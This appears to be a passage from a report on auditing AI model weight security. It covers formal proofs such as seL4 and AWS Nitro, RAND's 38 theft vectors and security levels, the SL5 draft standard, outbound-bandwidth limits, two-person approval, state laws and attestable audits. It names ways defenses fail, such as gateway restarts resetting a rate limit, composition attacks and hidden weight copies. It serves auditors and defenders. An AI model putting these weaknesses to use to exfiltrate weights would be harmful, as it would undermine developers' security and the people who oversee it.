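| The hardware, including its caches, behaves as modeled | Exact processor model, known hardware faults, test results |
| No device overwrites memory on its own initiative | A list of devices, and proofs or hardware restrictions for those with direct memory access |
| The hardware model includes every channel through which information can leak | Separate evidence on timing leaks |

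The Foundation says the last assumption is false. Its confidentiality theorem is still valid, but it covers only the channels in the model, which don't include timing. The Foundation also says that for one part of the reasoning on virtual memory, the proof assistant can't confirm that the developers included every necessary condition, and "you have to trust us". On configurations with binary correctness, users at least don't have to trust the compiler.

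This candor is useful because the defects have turned up in the areas covered by the assumptions. The Foundation reports no defects in the roughly 10,000 lines of verified code since 2009, but it reports small ones in every class of unverified code, including the startup code and the parts that depend on assumptions about hardware and compilers. The developers are reporting on their own work, but the code and proofs are public, so an outsider who found a defect could easily contradict them.

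Tests of CompCert, a verified C compiler, offer independent support. Researchers tested several compilers with random programs and found hundreds of bugs in the mainstream ones but only a handful in CompCert, all in an unverified part.

No public evidence shows that seL4's proofs have earned a formal certificate. The seL4 Foundation argues that the proofs exceed what EAL7 requires of the design documents, which is true for configurations with a full set of proofs, but it names no Common Criteria or DO-178C certificate for the kernel. The Foundation also knows of nobody who has qualified Isabelle/HOL for DO-178C. A commenter in the forum thread *Performance comparison with non-L4 kernels* thought that the verified kernel could "easily" reach EAL7 if somebody took the trouble. That is probably too optimistic, since a certificate also requires the other five classes of evidence and somebody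 to pay for the evaluation.

### The National Academies on defense software

The US National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) assesses how the Department of Defense could gain more confidence in its software. It calls formal methods the "gold standard" and finds that they have moved from research into practice. It also recommends that the department strongly encourage developers to use them for highly critical components.

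The committee's report lists several limits of formal methods. They work best on software designed with proofs in mind, so older code is a poor candidate. Writing a formal model of a program can be as hard as writing the program. The model may also omit timing or misrepresent the hardware, which the committee considers perhaps the most important problem.

The committee proposes combining proofs with other evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that a system has specific security properties, backed by evidence that others can audit. It wants automatically checkable evidence for the parts that change often, and written arguments for the overall design, which changes rarely. It also wants developers to reuse arguments, so that the case for a particular hypervisor can serve every system that runs on it.

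Nobody yet has a good method for adding up such evidence. Suppose the isolation of virtual machines depends on three parts that fail with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃. The chance that at least one fails is then at most

*p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃

If the figures are 1% for the core code, 2% for the device code and 3% for staff procedures, the total is at most 6%. A perfect proof about the core code would reduce that limit to 5%. The actual figures are unknown, and the committee says both theory and practice need to advance. It therefore recommends pilot projects through DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, rather than a general requirement.

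The committee also warns that relying on human judgment could turn an assurance case into something like a trial, with advocates, expert witnesses and unpredictable outcomes. This seems to be a risk for cloud and AI audits too, where the company under audit usually employs the only people who know the system well.

### What cloud and AI audits could borrow

The easiest practice to copy is naming the exact version and configuration. A vendor that wants to extend a US Common Criteria certificate to a changed product must submit its security claims with the changes marked, according to the consultancy Corsec's *Common Criteria Updates*. A SOC 2 auditor could require the same for the specification of a bucket check, so that any temporary loosening would be on record.

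Auditors could adopt aviation's rule that every assumption needs its own justification. AWS's public summaries of the Nitro proof identify the compiler and hardware assumptions but don't show what evidence supports each one in a particular data center.

Certification bodies could also let a proof replace weaker evidence. The *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* report that an early draft of the European standard for operating systems, written to support the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, didn't mention formal verification. The maker of a verified kernel would still have had to scan the code for memory errors that the proof already ruled out. June Andronick, who heads Proofcraft, proposed three additions under which developers use formal verification to establish correctness, integrity and confidentiality. The drafting group accepted them, but the standard wasn't final as of September 2026. Proofcraft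 would benefit from the change, but its complaint about duplicate work is fair.

A panel at the same summit discussed why regulators are still reluctant to require proofs for certification. Regulators don't want to require a technique with too few tools and trained people. Companies won't invest in tools or training without a market, which depends partly on regulators. An AI weight-security standard would face the same deadlock if it required proofs everywhere from the start.

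### The cost in time, expertise and frozen configurations

Klein reports that the original seL4 proof took about 20 person-years, including 9 for tools and other groundwork, and estimates that a similar kernel would need 6. For comparison, he cites an industry rule of thumb of $10,000 per line for an EAL6 certificate, or $87 million for seL4. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, gives the rule as $1,000 per line, or $8.7 million. Neither version comes with data, so a company shouldn't base a budget on either.

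The effort that changes require is better documented. Adding one simple function to seL4 took a day of programming and less than a week of proof work. Another change affected under 5% of the code but took about a person-year to verify, because it broke properties that much of the proof relied on. According to Heiser (2026), proof effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so a specification twice as long needs about four times the work.

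These costs discourage developers from changing a verified system, and sometimes the proof itself rules out changes. Until June 2026, seL4's proof of confidentiality held only if developers set the processor schedule when they built the kernel and never changed it. Proofcraft has since verified a version that can switch between schedules while running. ABB, which makes control systems for power and transport, is trying a different approach. It uses seL4 to isolate the certified functions so that engineers can update the rest without repeating the whole certification.

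Proofs can also make software easier to change. The National Academies describe how, in 2024, AWS replaced the program that decides whether to allow each request to its services with a formally verified version. This program runs more than a billion times per second, and the bucket proof assumes that it works correctly. The AWS team says it has since changed the program quickly and with confidence, because a new proof shows whether the code still matches the specification. Most AWS customers, however, lack the specialists that AWS has for this work.

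Most of the people who specified and verified the systems in the National Academies' examples had a doctorate in a related field or were working toward one. AI is reducing the need for such specialists to write proofs, as Martin Dehnel-Wild of the software company Kry10 argued at the seL4 summit, so the person-years from 2009 are probably a poor guide to how much work a new proof would take. The National Academies found that the defense department's purchasing staff also need expertise, so that they can specify how much assurance they need and evaluate the evidence they get. An audit firm would need at least one person who can read a specification and recognize what is missing from it.

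## What do auditors of AI weight security have to check?

An auditor of weight security has to check everything that could let a copy of the weights leave the company, from firewall rules to the loyalty of the staff. RAND's 2024 study is the usual starting point. A task force published a draft standard for the highest security level in March 2026, and Illinois will require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. None of these determines how strong the protection has to be for a particular model, so the developer largely decides.

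### Thirty-eight ways to steal the weights

RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts, including government security staff and people from leading AI companies, and listed 38 "attack vectors", ways for an attacker to reach the weights or get closer to them. Attackers have used the vast majority of these vectors against real systems. The first three columns of the table below summarize RAND's nine categories, and the last suggests evidence that an auditor could request.

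| Category | Vectors | Example | Evidence to request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | 4 | Exploiting a flaw the vendor doesn't know about | Update records, results of attack tests |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into giving up a password | Login logs, rules on hardware login keys |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | A backdoor in an encryption product | Design and code of the system that grants access |
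| Bypassing the main defenses | 3 | A second, less secure copy of the weights | A search for copies |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Training an imitation on the model's answers | Query limits and monitoring |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Reading signals that equipment gives off | Shielding measurements |
| Physical access | 7 | Planting a device in the data center | Site visits, visitor logs |
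| Supply chain | 3 | Malicious code in a software library | Supplier and software inventories |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribery or extortion | Vetting records, lists of who has access |

Strength in one category doesn't compensate for weakness in another. If a company protects its main copy of the weights well but a researcher has left another copy on an ordinary server, a thief can steal that copy instead. A random sample of servers would probably miss it, just as a random sample of code would probably miss a few short encryption keys.

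Attackers may also get in through systems that an audit normally doesn't cover. The breach of LastPass, a password manager, began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. The media software's vendor had fixed the flaw more than two years earlier, but the computer still had the old version.

RAND's list covers only theft, copying and imitation of the weights. It leaves out tampering with a model and theft of the source code or training methods, so an auditor who works through all 38 vectors still hasn't covered all of AI security.

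### Five attackers and five security levels

RAND sorts attackers into five classes by their resources and skill, and defines a security level for each. Every level includes all the measures from the levels below it. The last column gives the number of independent layers of defense RAND recommends to keep a single failure from exposing the weights.

| Level | Attacker the system should stop | Some measures that first appear here | Layers |
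|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access logs | – |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews | – |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Copy-resistant interfaces to the weights, attack tests by an elite outside team | 2 |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups in their standard operations | Hardware limits on output, confidential computing | 4 |
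| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A completely isolated network, formal verification of key hardware | 8 |

Confidential computing uses a processor's hardware to protect data from the rest of the machine while a program is using that data. RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that it was a promising next step, though in mid-2024 it wasn't yet ready for production use with model weights.

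To assign defenses to security levels, RAND asked experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each attack. A defense against an attack generally first appears at the lowest level whose attacker scores above 1. Eight of the 38 attacks are probably infeasible for the three least capable classes but feasible for one or both of the two most capable. A company that has dealt only with criminals may therefore have no defense against these eight attacks, and its auditor may not know to check for one.

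A security level is a claim that the system would stop a certain kind of attacker. RAND's list of measures for each level is an estimate of the minimum needed to do that. An auditor can check each measure, but confirming them all doesn't establish that the system would stop the attacker. RAND describes the lists as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime".

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. An auditor who certified a company at SL4 would have to take a side in this dispute with little experience to draw on. Most advanced attackers remain inside a system for years before anyone notices, so the absence of a known theft is weak evidence that no theft has happened.

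The definitions are also weaker than they sound. An SL4 system "can likely thwart most" of the relevant operations. Suppose it stops each attempt with a probability of 90%. If ten independent attempts follow, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

The auditor also has to check which copies of the weights the claim covers. RAND considers five settings: training, research, internal use, public access through an interface, and installation at another organization. A company could truthfully claim SL3 for its training cluster while a partner runs the same model with much weaker protection.

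### A draft standard for SL5

In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve with existing technology. The SL5 Task Force, a project of the nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology, wants US developers to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029. The task force's first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), is designed to defend against an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, up to $1 billion and several years. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed but don't necessarily endorse every requirement.

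The draft is an overlay of 43 controls on NIST SP 800-53, the catalog that FedRAMP also uses. Many SP 800-53 controls contain blanks for each organization to fill in, such as which actions require authorization by two people. An overlay fills in some of these blanks and adds guidance. The draft is convenient for auditors because they already have procedures for assessing SP 800-53 controls.

The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting, so meeting all 43 of its controls wouldn't be enough to reach SL5. It includes SA-17, the control on system design, but neither of the SA-17 enhancements that require a formal proof, and its guidance on SA-17 concerns the supply chain. An auditor working from the draft therefore couldn't insist on a formal model of the security policy, even though RAND's list for SL5 includes formal verification of key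 hardware.

### Isolated enclaves and signed code

Under the draft, a company develops its most sensitive models on a network with no outside connections. Within that network, "weight enclaves" hold the weights and every system that needs direct access to them, such as the machines that train or run the model. Each enclave must be in a single facility, and no network may connect two enclaves directly.

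An enclave runs only code that the company has tested and cryptographically signed. Researchers are not allowed to use interactive coding sessions there, though many of them normally work that way. Researchers and AI models that run experiments can try unreviewed code on the wider isolated network, but only in confined environments without direct access to the weights.

An auditor can check fairly easily that a machine rejects unsigned code. But a signature shows only that someone with the signing key approved the program, so the auditor also has to find out who holds the key, what tests a program must pass, and whether anyone can skip them.

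Even good tests of each program may not be enough. Thiergart and colleagues warn of "composition attacks", in which an attacker combines several permitted operations to extract data that none of them would release alone. For instance, one program might be allowed to convert weights into another format, and a second to write results to a file that leaves the enclave. Current AI chips have no mechanism to prevent this. Their draft mentions two possible remedies: hardware that attests to the whole sequence of tasks, and a restricted set of operations verified both individually and in combination.

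On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory protection also depends partly on the computer's main processor, whereas the draft calls for an AI chip that protects itself even if an attacker controls the rest of the machine. Commercial suppliers also exclude physical attacks from the protection they promise. Remote attestation from such a chip can still be useful evidence of protection, but only against the attackers its maker designed it to resist.

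### A limit on outbound data

Frontier models are very large, but most of the output a company needs from them is fairly small. The draft therefore requires hardware that limits how fast data can leave an enclave. The limit still works when an attacker has broken every other defense undetected.

Let *W* be the size of the weights, *R* the maximum outbound rate and *T* the time for which the company wants to hold out. The limit is low enough if

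*R* × *T* < *W*

A 2-terabyte model contains 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. A connection of 1 gigabit per second could transfer it out in about four and a half hours, and one of 1 megabit per second would take 185 days. To make the transfer take two years, the company would have to limit the rate to about 250 kilobits per second. That is enough for roughly 8,000 tokens (word fragments) of plain text per second, or 160 copies of the model each writing 50 tokens per second.

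This could be too little for a company that uses thousands of copies of the model as researchers. Thiergart and colleagues suggest moving systems that need a lot of data into the enclave, or removing the model's reasoning from its answers before they leave the enclave. RAND's experts disagreed about such limits in 2024. Some called them an extremely useful tool that would interfere little with legitimate work, while others thought they would be ineffective and would harm that work.

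An auditor who confirms that the hardware enforces 1 megabit per second has checked only *R*. The calculation also depends on less obvious facts:

- The thief may not need all 2 terabytes. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 makes a model somewhat worse but four times smaller, so the theft would take 46 days.
- The company may have several enclaves with the same model. A thief with access to four of them could take a different quarter from each, which would also reduce the time to 46 days. With the smaller version as well, it would be 12 days.
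- The limit doesn't apply to disks. Under the draft, transfers that are too large for the network have to travel on encrypted physical media, so the auditor needs to examine how the company records and guards those.

The task force still lists thresholds among its open questions. For now the company would pick the number, and the auditor would have to judge whether it is low enough. SP 800-53 also requires tests in which somebody tries to get data out, but the company chooses how often to run them.

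### Two people for every sensitive action

The draft requires two authorized people to approve sensitive operations on the weights or on the keys that protect them. At least one has to be a "custodian" from the most heavily vetted of five staff groups. The company should enforce this technically, for example by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither person can use it alone.

Suppose 20 people have access, and each has a 1% chance of being willing to help a thief. If any one of them can copy the weights, the chance that a willing helper exists is

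1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

If the theft needs two willing people, the chance falls to about 1.7%. This figure assumes they decide independently, which is optimistic because an intelligence service could recruit one employee and use that person to find another. An employee could also approve a colleague's request without reading it. The auditor should therefore check how long approvals take and how often approvers refuse, as well as whether the software requires two approvers.

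The number of people with access to the weights matters just as much. Some of RAND's experts insisted that a company can't secure its weights without drastically reducing that number, perhaps to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical.

Staff vetting may be the hardest part to audit. Private companies can't run the background checks that governments use for security clearances, and Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is good enough for SL5. An auditor can confirm that a company followed its vetting procedure, but not that the procedure would have exposed a trained spy.

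The draft also lets the company's own chief security officer or site manager accredit its secure facilities. One of the task force's open questions is whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. An outside auditor who has experience with such facilities would partly address this concern.

No company is likely to ask for an SL5 audit soon. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, current best practice falls short of SL5, and developers will probably automate AI research before they reach it.

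### What the law requires

As of December 2026, only Illinois has passed a law that will give an outside auditor a right to see evidence about weight security.

| Law | Duty concerning weights | What a private auditor may demand |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Publish and follow a framework that covers the security of unreleased weights | All materials reasonably necessary for the annual audit, from 2028 |
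| California SB 53 | Much the same | Nothing, because the law requires no audit |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same | Nothing, because the law requires no audit |
| EU AI Act | Adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and their physical infrastructure | Nothing, though the EU's AI Office can request documents |

The audit requirement in the Illinois law, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. From January 1, 2028, these developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe their "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer", whether by insiders or outsiders. RAND's list doesn't cover unauthorized modification.

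The Act sets no security level. If a developer promises roughly the measures in RAND's SL2 in its framework and carries them out, the auditor can report substantial compliance with this part of the law. SL2 isn't meant to stop insiders, so an engineer might still be able to steal the weights. SOC 2 has the same weakness.

The auditor has a broad right of access, which includes unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. The developer may impose security rules, such as a ban on copying documents or a requirement to review them on site. These rules are reasonable because a detailed description of the defenses would help a thief, but they could make a formal proof harder to check. An auditor who cannot take the files away has to rerun the proof on the developer's premises and confirm that the computer there has a genuine copy of the proof checker.

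The Act doesn't list acceptable kinds of evidence. The auditor has to follow generally accepted auditing standards, have access to technical experts in frontier AI safety, and describe the method and the information reviewed. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result, but the developer chooses and pays the auditor. The public gets a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days after the developer receives it.

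The Act's incident reports will be of limited help to auditors. A theft of weights counts as a "critical safety incident" in its own right only if it results in death or bodily injury. A theft by a foreign agency that only studied the weights would not meet that condition. A developer could therefore know of a theft and still have an empty incident record, so the auditor should ask about thefts directly.

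Illinois may also let developers comply through an equivalent federal law, if Congress passes one. That law would have to require audits of risk assessments and incident reporting, but the Act doesn't specifically require those audits to cover weight security.

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025. According to Mayer Brown (2025), a framework under that law must also cover the security of unreleased weights and the use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the definitions and requirements in California, New York and Illinois as nearly identical, apart from the Illinois audit. In California and New York, an auditor gets whatever access the developer agrees to in a contract.

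The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI gives more detail on the duty in the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter commit to a security goal that specifies which attackers they intend to stop. This would be more useful to an auditor than a bare promise of "cybersecurity practices", because the auditor can test the company's security measures against it.

### How much confidence an audit can give

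RAND's levels describe how strong an attacker the defenses should stop, but not how thoroughly anyone has checked those defenses. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a second scale for how thorough the check was, with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). A buyer who compared only security levels would probably trust the wrong company if one developer claimed SL4 on the basis of a light AAL-1 audit, while a more rigorous audit of a competitor established only SL2.

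At the lower assurance levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At AAL-2, the auditor has more access to confidential information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at the whole organization. At AAL-4, the auditor can rule out significant deception by the company.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that every frontier developer start with AAL-1 and that the most advanced ones aim for AAL-2 soon. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet technically or organizationally feasible, and want developers and auditors to run pilots.

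This is a serious limitation for weight security because a single hidden copy can defeat every other measure. A company could show its auditor a well-built enclave and leave out a second cluster with the same weights, either to deceive the auditor or because it forgot about the cluster. At AAL-1 or AAL-2, the auditor can look for signs of such a cluster, such as spending on chips that don't appear in the inventory, but can't rule it out with great confidence.

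Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to carry explicit assumptions and to lapse automatically when an important one no longer holds. A finding about the bandwidth limit might read:

> A thief would need at least 180 days to copy the model through the network. This finding lapses if the outbound limit rises above 1 megabit per second, if a usable version of the model smaller than 2 terabytes exists, or if the company opens a second enclave with the same weights.

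A program can easily monitor the first condition. The second is harder to monitor because an engineer could make a smaller version without telling anyone, and the auditor would need some way to detect that. Brundage and colleagues propose combining automatic monitoring for settings that change quickly, a new review after a major release or incident, and periodic deep assessments of things that change more slowly, such as governance.

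Their proposal is ambitious, and its contributors include many people at organizations that evaluate AI systems and could gain work from it. But even without the rest of the scheme, an auditor could state in a weight-security report today the conditions under which its findings lapse.

### What developers' current outside checks cover

Brundage and colleagues rate the best outside checks of AI companies in early 2026 at AAL-1. When developers give outsiders confidential access, they usually do so through individual contracts whose terms are rarely public, and they can influence the timing and scope of the checks and what gets published.

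The outside checks that developers advertise most are general. Anthropic and OpenAI both have SOC 2 reports and certificates for ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. An ISO 27001 auditor checks that a company identifies its security risks, chooses controls to deal with them and keeps the process running. The company decides how much risk to accept, so two companies with the same certificate could be at SL2 and SL4, and neither the certificate nor a SOC 2 opinion would show the difference.

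Developers also describe their own weight security. When Anthropic activated stricter safeguards in May 2025, it announced that it required two people to authorize access to weights, allowed only approved programs on employees' computers, and had begun to limit outbound bandwidth from the places where it keeps weights. These resemble three of the main measures in the SL5 draft, though Anthropic aimed them at much less capable attackers than SL5 does. The claims are specific enough for an auditor to test, though the announcement itself isn't an audit. To test the bandwidth limit, the auditor would need the actual rate, the size of the smallest usable model and a list of every outbound route.

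## Which claims about weight security could an auditor accept on a proof?

An auditor could accept a proof for claims about settings, such as which identities may read the weight files and which networks can reach them. A proof can also settle claims about a few small programs, such as a gateway that limits outbound data. No proof can establish that the staff are loyal or that nobody has tampered with a chip, and an attacker who can't get past the settings will probably target the staff or the hardware next.

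### Sorting the claims

| Claim | Can a proof settle it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Only listed identities may read the weight files | Yes, now, over the real settings | Access policies are already exact, and solvers analyze most of them in under a second |
| No network path leads from the weight cluster to the internet except through the gateway | Yes, now, over the real settings | A program can read every route and firewall rule |
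| Only listed administrators may change those settings | Yes, now, over the real settings | Access policies also govern who may edit them |
| One virtual machine can't read another's memory | For a small component | AWS has proved this for the operations its Nitro proof covers |
| The gateway never exceeds its bandwidth limit | For a small component | The program can be short and rarely needs to change |
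| The gateway releases nothing without approval from two accounts | For a small component | The rule is exact, but it concerns accounts, and one person may control both |
| Staff are loyal | No | Nobody has a formal model of a person's intentions |
| Nobody has tampered with the hardware | No | The proof takes the hardware's behavior as given |
| Nobody has copied a password or key | No | A request with a stolen key looks the same as an honest one |

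For claims about settings, the auditor can obtain the actual policy, because the solver reads the same policy that the cloud provider enforces. If the claim is about a program, somebody has to write a proof first, and the auditor then needs evidence that the machine runs that program.

Developers' public claims usually need rewording before anyone can prove them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. "By default" implies that exceptions may exist, so a provable version would be "every route from the clusters to the internet uses an exception on the attached list". Anthropic also reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data. A solver would struggle to check "reduced", but it can check the current accounts against an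 approved list.

### Does the Nitro proof cover the machines that hold frontier weights?

The Nitro Isolation Engine probably does not run on the machines that run frontier models. AWS has released it on machines with its Graviton5 processor. Frontier models run on accelerators, chips such as Nvidia's GPUs that do the model's calculations, and AWS's Nvidia machines have generally used main processors from Intel, AMD or Nvidia.

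The proofs would still not fully cover a machine that combined accelerators with a Graviton5 processor. Accelerators normally connect to the main processor as PCI devices, and in mid-2026 AWS had not yet proved the engine's code for managing those devices. The published theorems also don't cover the accelerators' own memory or the cables that link thousands of them together, both of which the weights pass through.

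Isolation between customers matters less here, because a developer that trains a frontier model normally fills entire machines. Its own staff, its own software and the cloud operator pose a greater risk than other customers do. The Nitro proof could still help with smaller machines around the cluster, such as those running the gateway or the service that holds the encryption keys. If one of these were a virtual machine on a Graviton5 server, an auditor could use the proof as evidence that another customer on the same server can't read that machine's memory.

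### Proving a bandwidth limit

A gateway that limits outbound data is a good candidate for a proof because the main argument takes only a few lines. Suppose the gateway keeps a credit *c*, measured in bits, which grows by *R* bits per second up to a ceiling *B*. Sending *k* bits reduces *c* by *k*, and the gateway blocks any transmission larger than *c*.

Engineers first prove that every operation in the code keeps *c* between 0 and *B*. Now take any period of *t* seconds that starts with credit *c*₀ and ends with credit *c*₁. The gateway can spend only the credit it had or gained, minus what is left:

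bits sent ≤ *c*₀ + *R* × *t* − *c*₁ ≤ *B* + *R* × *t*

With *R* at 1 megabit per second and *B* at 1 gigabyte, exfiltrating a 2-terabyte model would still take about 185 days, because the initial gigabyte makes almost no difference.

The auditor should ask what happens when the gateway restarts. If the credit returns to *B* each time, an attacker who can restart the gateway once a minute can send out another gigabyte every minute. On a fast enough line, the attacker could take all the weights in 2,000 restarts, or about 33 hours. The proof would still be correct for a gateway that never restarts, so the formal model has to include restarts. A reviewer who understands the inequality but has never written a proof could find this problem.

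### "Only three service roles can read the weights"

Tamarack, an invented developer, stores the weights of its best model on AWS. It tells its auditor that only three service roles, *train*, *serve* and *evaluate*, can read them. A role is an identity that a program or person can take on for a limited time.

The auditor first asks where the weights are. Tamarack supplies an inventory *B* of 14 storage buckets and exports the policies on those buckets and on every identity in its accounts.

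Write *p* for the identity that sends a request, *b* for the bucket and *e* for the circumstances, such as the network. Let May(*p*, *b*, *e*) be true when the combined policies allow the request to read a file. The specification is

for every *b* in *B*, every *p* and every *e*: May(*p*, *b*, *e*) ⇒ *p* ∈ {train, serve, evaluate}

The solver looks for a violation in one bucket at a time:

May(*p*, *b*, *e*) ∧ *p* ≠ train ∧ *p* ≠ serve ∧ *p* ≠ evaluate

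Suppose the solver finds none in 13 of the 14 buckets. For the 14th, it returns *p* = restore, a role that belonged to a backup system Tamarack stopped using last year. Tamarack deletes that role's permission and runs the solver again, which now returns "unsatisfiable" for all 14.

This proves that, under the policies the solver analyzed, no identity except the three roles can read a file in those 14 buckets. The auditor needs five assumptions to infer Tamarack's original sentence from this result.

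| Assumption | How it could be false | Separate evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The 14 buckets hold every copy of the weights | A researcher saved a copy on a shared disk | A search of all storage, and a comparison of the inventory with the storage bill |
| Only the intended programs can act as the three roles | A contractor may take on *evaluate*, or a thief has its login key | A check of who may take on each role, and login records |
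| Those programs don't pass the weights on | A debugging function writes them to a log | Code review, attack tests and a limit on outbound data |
| AWS enforces the policies as the formula represents them | The translation into a formula contains a mistake | Test requests from forbidden roles, and AWS's SOC 2 report |
| The policies stayed within the specification all year | An engineer loosened one for an afternoon | A match between the log of policy edits and the log of solver runs |

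The inventory is the most important assumption, because the formula covers only what the inventory lists. Suppose Tamarack pays for 9,412 terabytes of storage and can account for 9,403. The missing 9 terabytes could hold four copies of a 2-terabyte model. Copies on the accelerator machines' own disks may not show up on the bill, so the auditor has to check those disks separately.

Tamarack could make the inventory less critical by encrypting every stored copy under one key and proving who may use the key. A thief could not read a stray encrypted file without the key. But any program that decrypts the weights could still save an unencrypted copy, so the auditor also has to examine the programs that use the three roles.

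Another automatic check can support the assumption about who can take on the roles. Suppose the contractor's role, *debug*, is allowed to take on *build*, and *build* is allowed to take on *evaluate*. The contractor can then reach the weights in two steps, even though the original proof is still correct. A program can follow all such chains, much as Tiros follows network routes, and prove that none starts outside an approved list. The program can't check whether the person using an approved login is the one Tamarack gave it to.

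The auditor could therefore report the proved statement about the 14 buckets with very high confidence and give the usual reasonable assurance on the controls behind the five assumptions. Tamarack's original claim deserves no more confidence than the weakest of those controls.

### From source code to the running program

A proof about the gateway's source code is useful only if the gateway runs that code. Remote attestation can make the connection in three steps:

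1. The developer proves that the source code has the property.
2. The auditor compiles the same source code and computes the fingerprint *h* of the resulting program.
3. The gateway's chip signs a statement that it has loaded a program with fingerprint *h*.

If the fingerprints match, the machine loaded the program that the auditor compiled. This works only if the same source code always compiles to exactly the same file, and many compilers insert the date or a folder name, which changes the file. The auditor should also send a random number for the chip to include in its signature, so that a dishonest developer can't replay an old statement. Settings that the program loads later need their own fingerprint, or a gateway with the right code but a limit of 10 gigabits per second would pass.

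The compiler remains an assumption here, but engineers can remove that assumption by proving properties of the compiled program directly. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a machine-checked proof of how a complete compiled program behaves on Linux and on x86, the instruction set of Intel and AMD processors. Zellic, a security firm that worked on the proof, believes it is the first of its kind to be published. With such a proof, the auditor can compare the chip's fingerprint with the fingerprint of the file in the proof and skip the compilation step.

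Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that uses remote attestation in an audit. They wanted to test a model for safety when the developer won't share the weights, the auditor won't share the test questions, and neither trusts the other. Their prototype runs in an enclave, an isolated virtual machine that even the owner of the computer can't look into. This is how it works:

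1. The enclave starts and creates an encryption key. The chip signs a statement containing the key and the fingerprint of the enclave's software.
2. The developer and the auditor check the statement. The developer encrypts the model for the enclave, and the auditor encrypts the test program and questions.
3. The enclave runs the test and releases a single overall result.
4. The chip signs a statement that binds the result to the fingerprints of the model and the test, and the enclave publishes it in a public log.

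A user can later ask for a signed statement that the model answering their questions is the one whose result was published. Without that statement, a developer could have a safe model tested and then offer customers a different one.

Schnabl and colleagues ran the prototype on AWS's Nitro Enclaves with a small version of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. They used 500 prompts for each of three tests, and compared running the model in the enclave with running it at higher precision on an ordinary GPU.

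| | Enclave | GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on a general knowledge test | 51.4% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.6% |

At these speeds, 100,000 tokens take about 15 hours in the enclave and 8 minutes on the GPU. The enclave costs 48 times as much. The summary figure from Schnabl and colleagues is lower, at 21.7 times, because it compares a GPU with an ordinary processor that has no enclave, and the enclave multiplies the cost by another 2.2. They expect that a version on GPUs with built-in confidential computing could reduce the overhead to about five times.

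The prototype shows that this kind of audit is possible for a model with 8 billion weights. A frontier model is much larger and needs many GPUs, and Schnabl and colleagues note that confidential computing didn't yet work across several GPUs. The parties also have to trust the maker of the hardware, which here was AWS. If they repeated the audit on another company's hardware, they could believe the result as long as they trusted one of the two companies, but a flaw in either company's hardware could leak the weights.

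The signed statement identifies the test program but does not show that it works correctly. Nobody proved anything about the prototype's test program, so the prototype demonstrates only the link between a program and a result. An auditor would need both that link and a proof to conclude that the running gateway enforces its limit.

### Checking a proof without taking secrets away

A developer may refuse to let its policies leave the building because they would tell a thief whom to target. The auditor can rerun a check on site and leave with very little:

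1. Before the visit, the auditor writes the specification, chooses a checker and records the fingerprints of both.
2. At the site, the auditor reads the policies directly from the cloud account, through a login that can't change anything. This prevents the developer from supplying edited copies.
3. The auditor runs the checker on a computer with no network connection, starting with a few faulty policies to confirm that it rejects them.
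4. The auditor keeps the specification, the answers and a fingerprint of the policies. The computer and everything else on it stay with the developer.

Tamarack's auditor would leave with 14 answers. If the solver finds a violation, the auditor can inspect it on site and record only that Tamarack fixed it.

The fingerprint lets a later auditor confirm which policies this one checked. A plain fingerprint can leak information, because an outsider who has guessed most of a policy could try different role names until the fingerprints match. The developer should therefore add a long random number *r* to the policies *P* before the auditor computes

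*h* = fingerprint(*r*, *P*)

The developer keeps *r* in a safe and reveals it only to somebody with a right to see the policies.

For a proof about a program, the auditor brings a proof checker. Proof assistants let people add statements without proving them, so a file can pass the checker even if its author assumed the hardest part. Common assistants can list all of these unproved statements. The auditor should print the list on site and compare it with the assumptions the developer disclosed.

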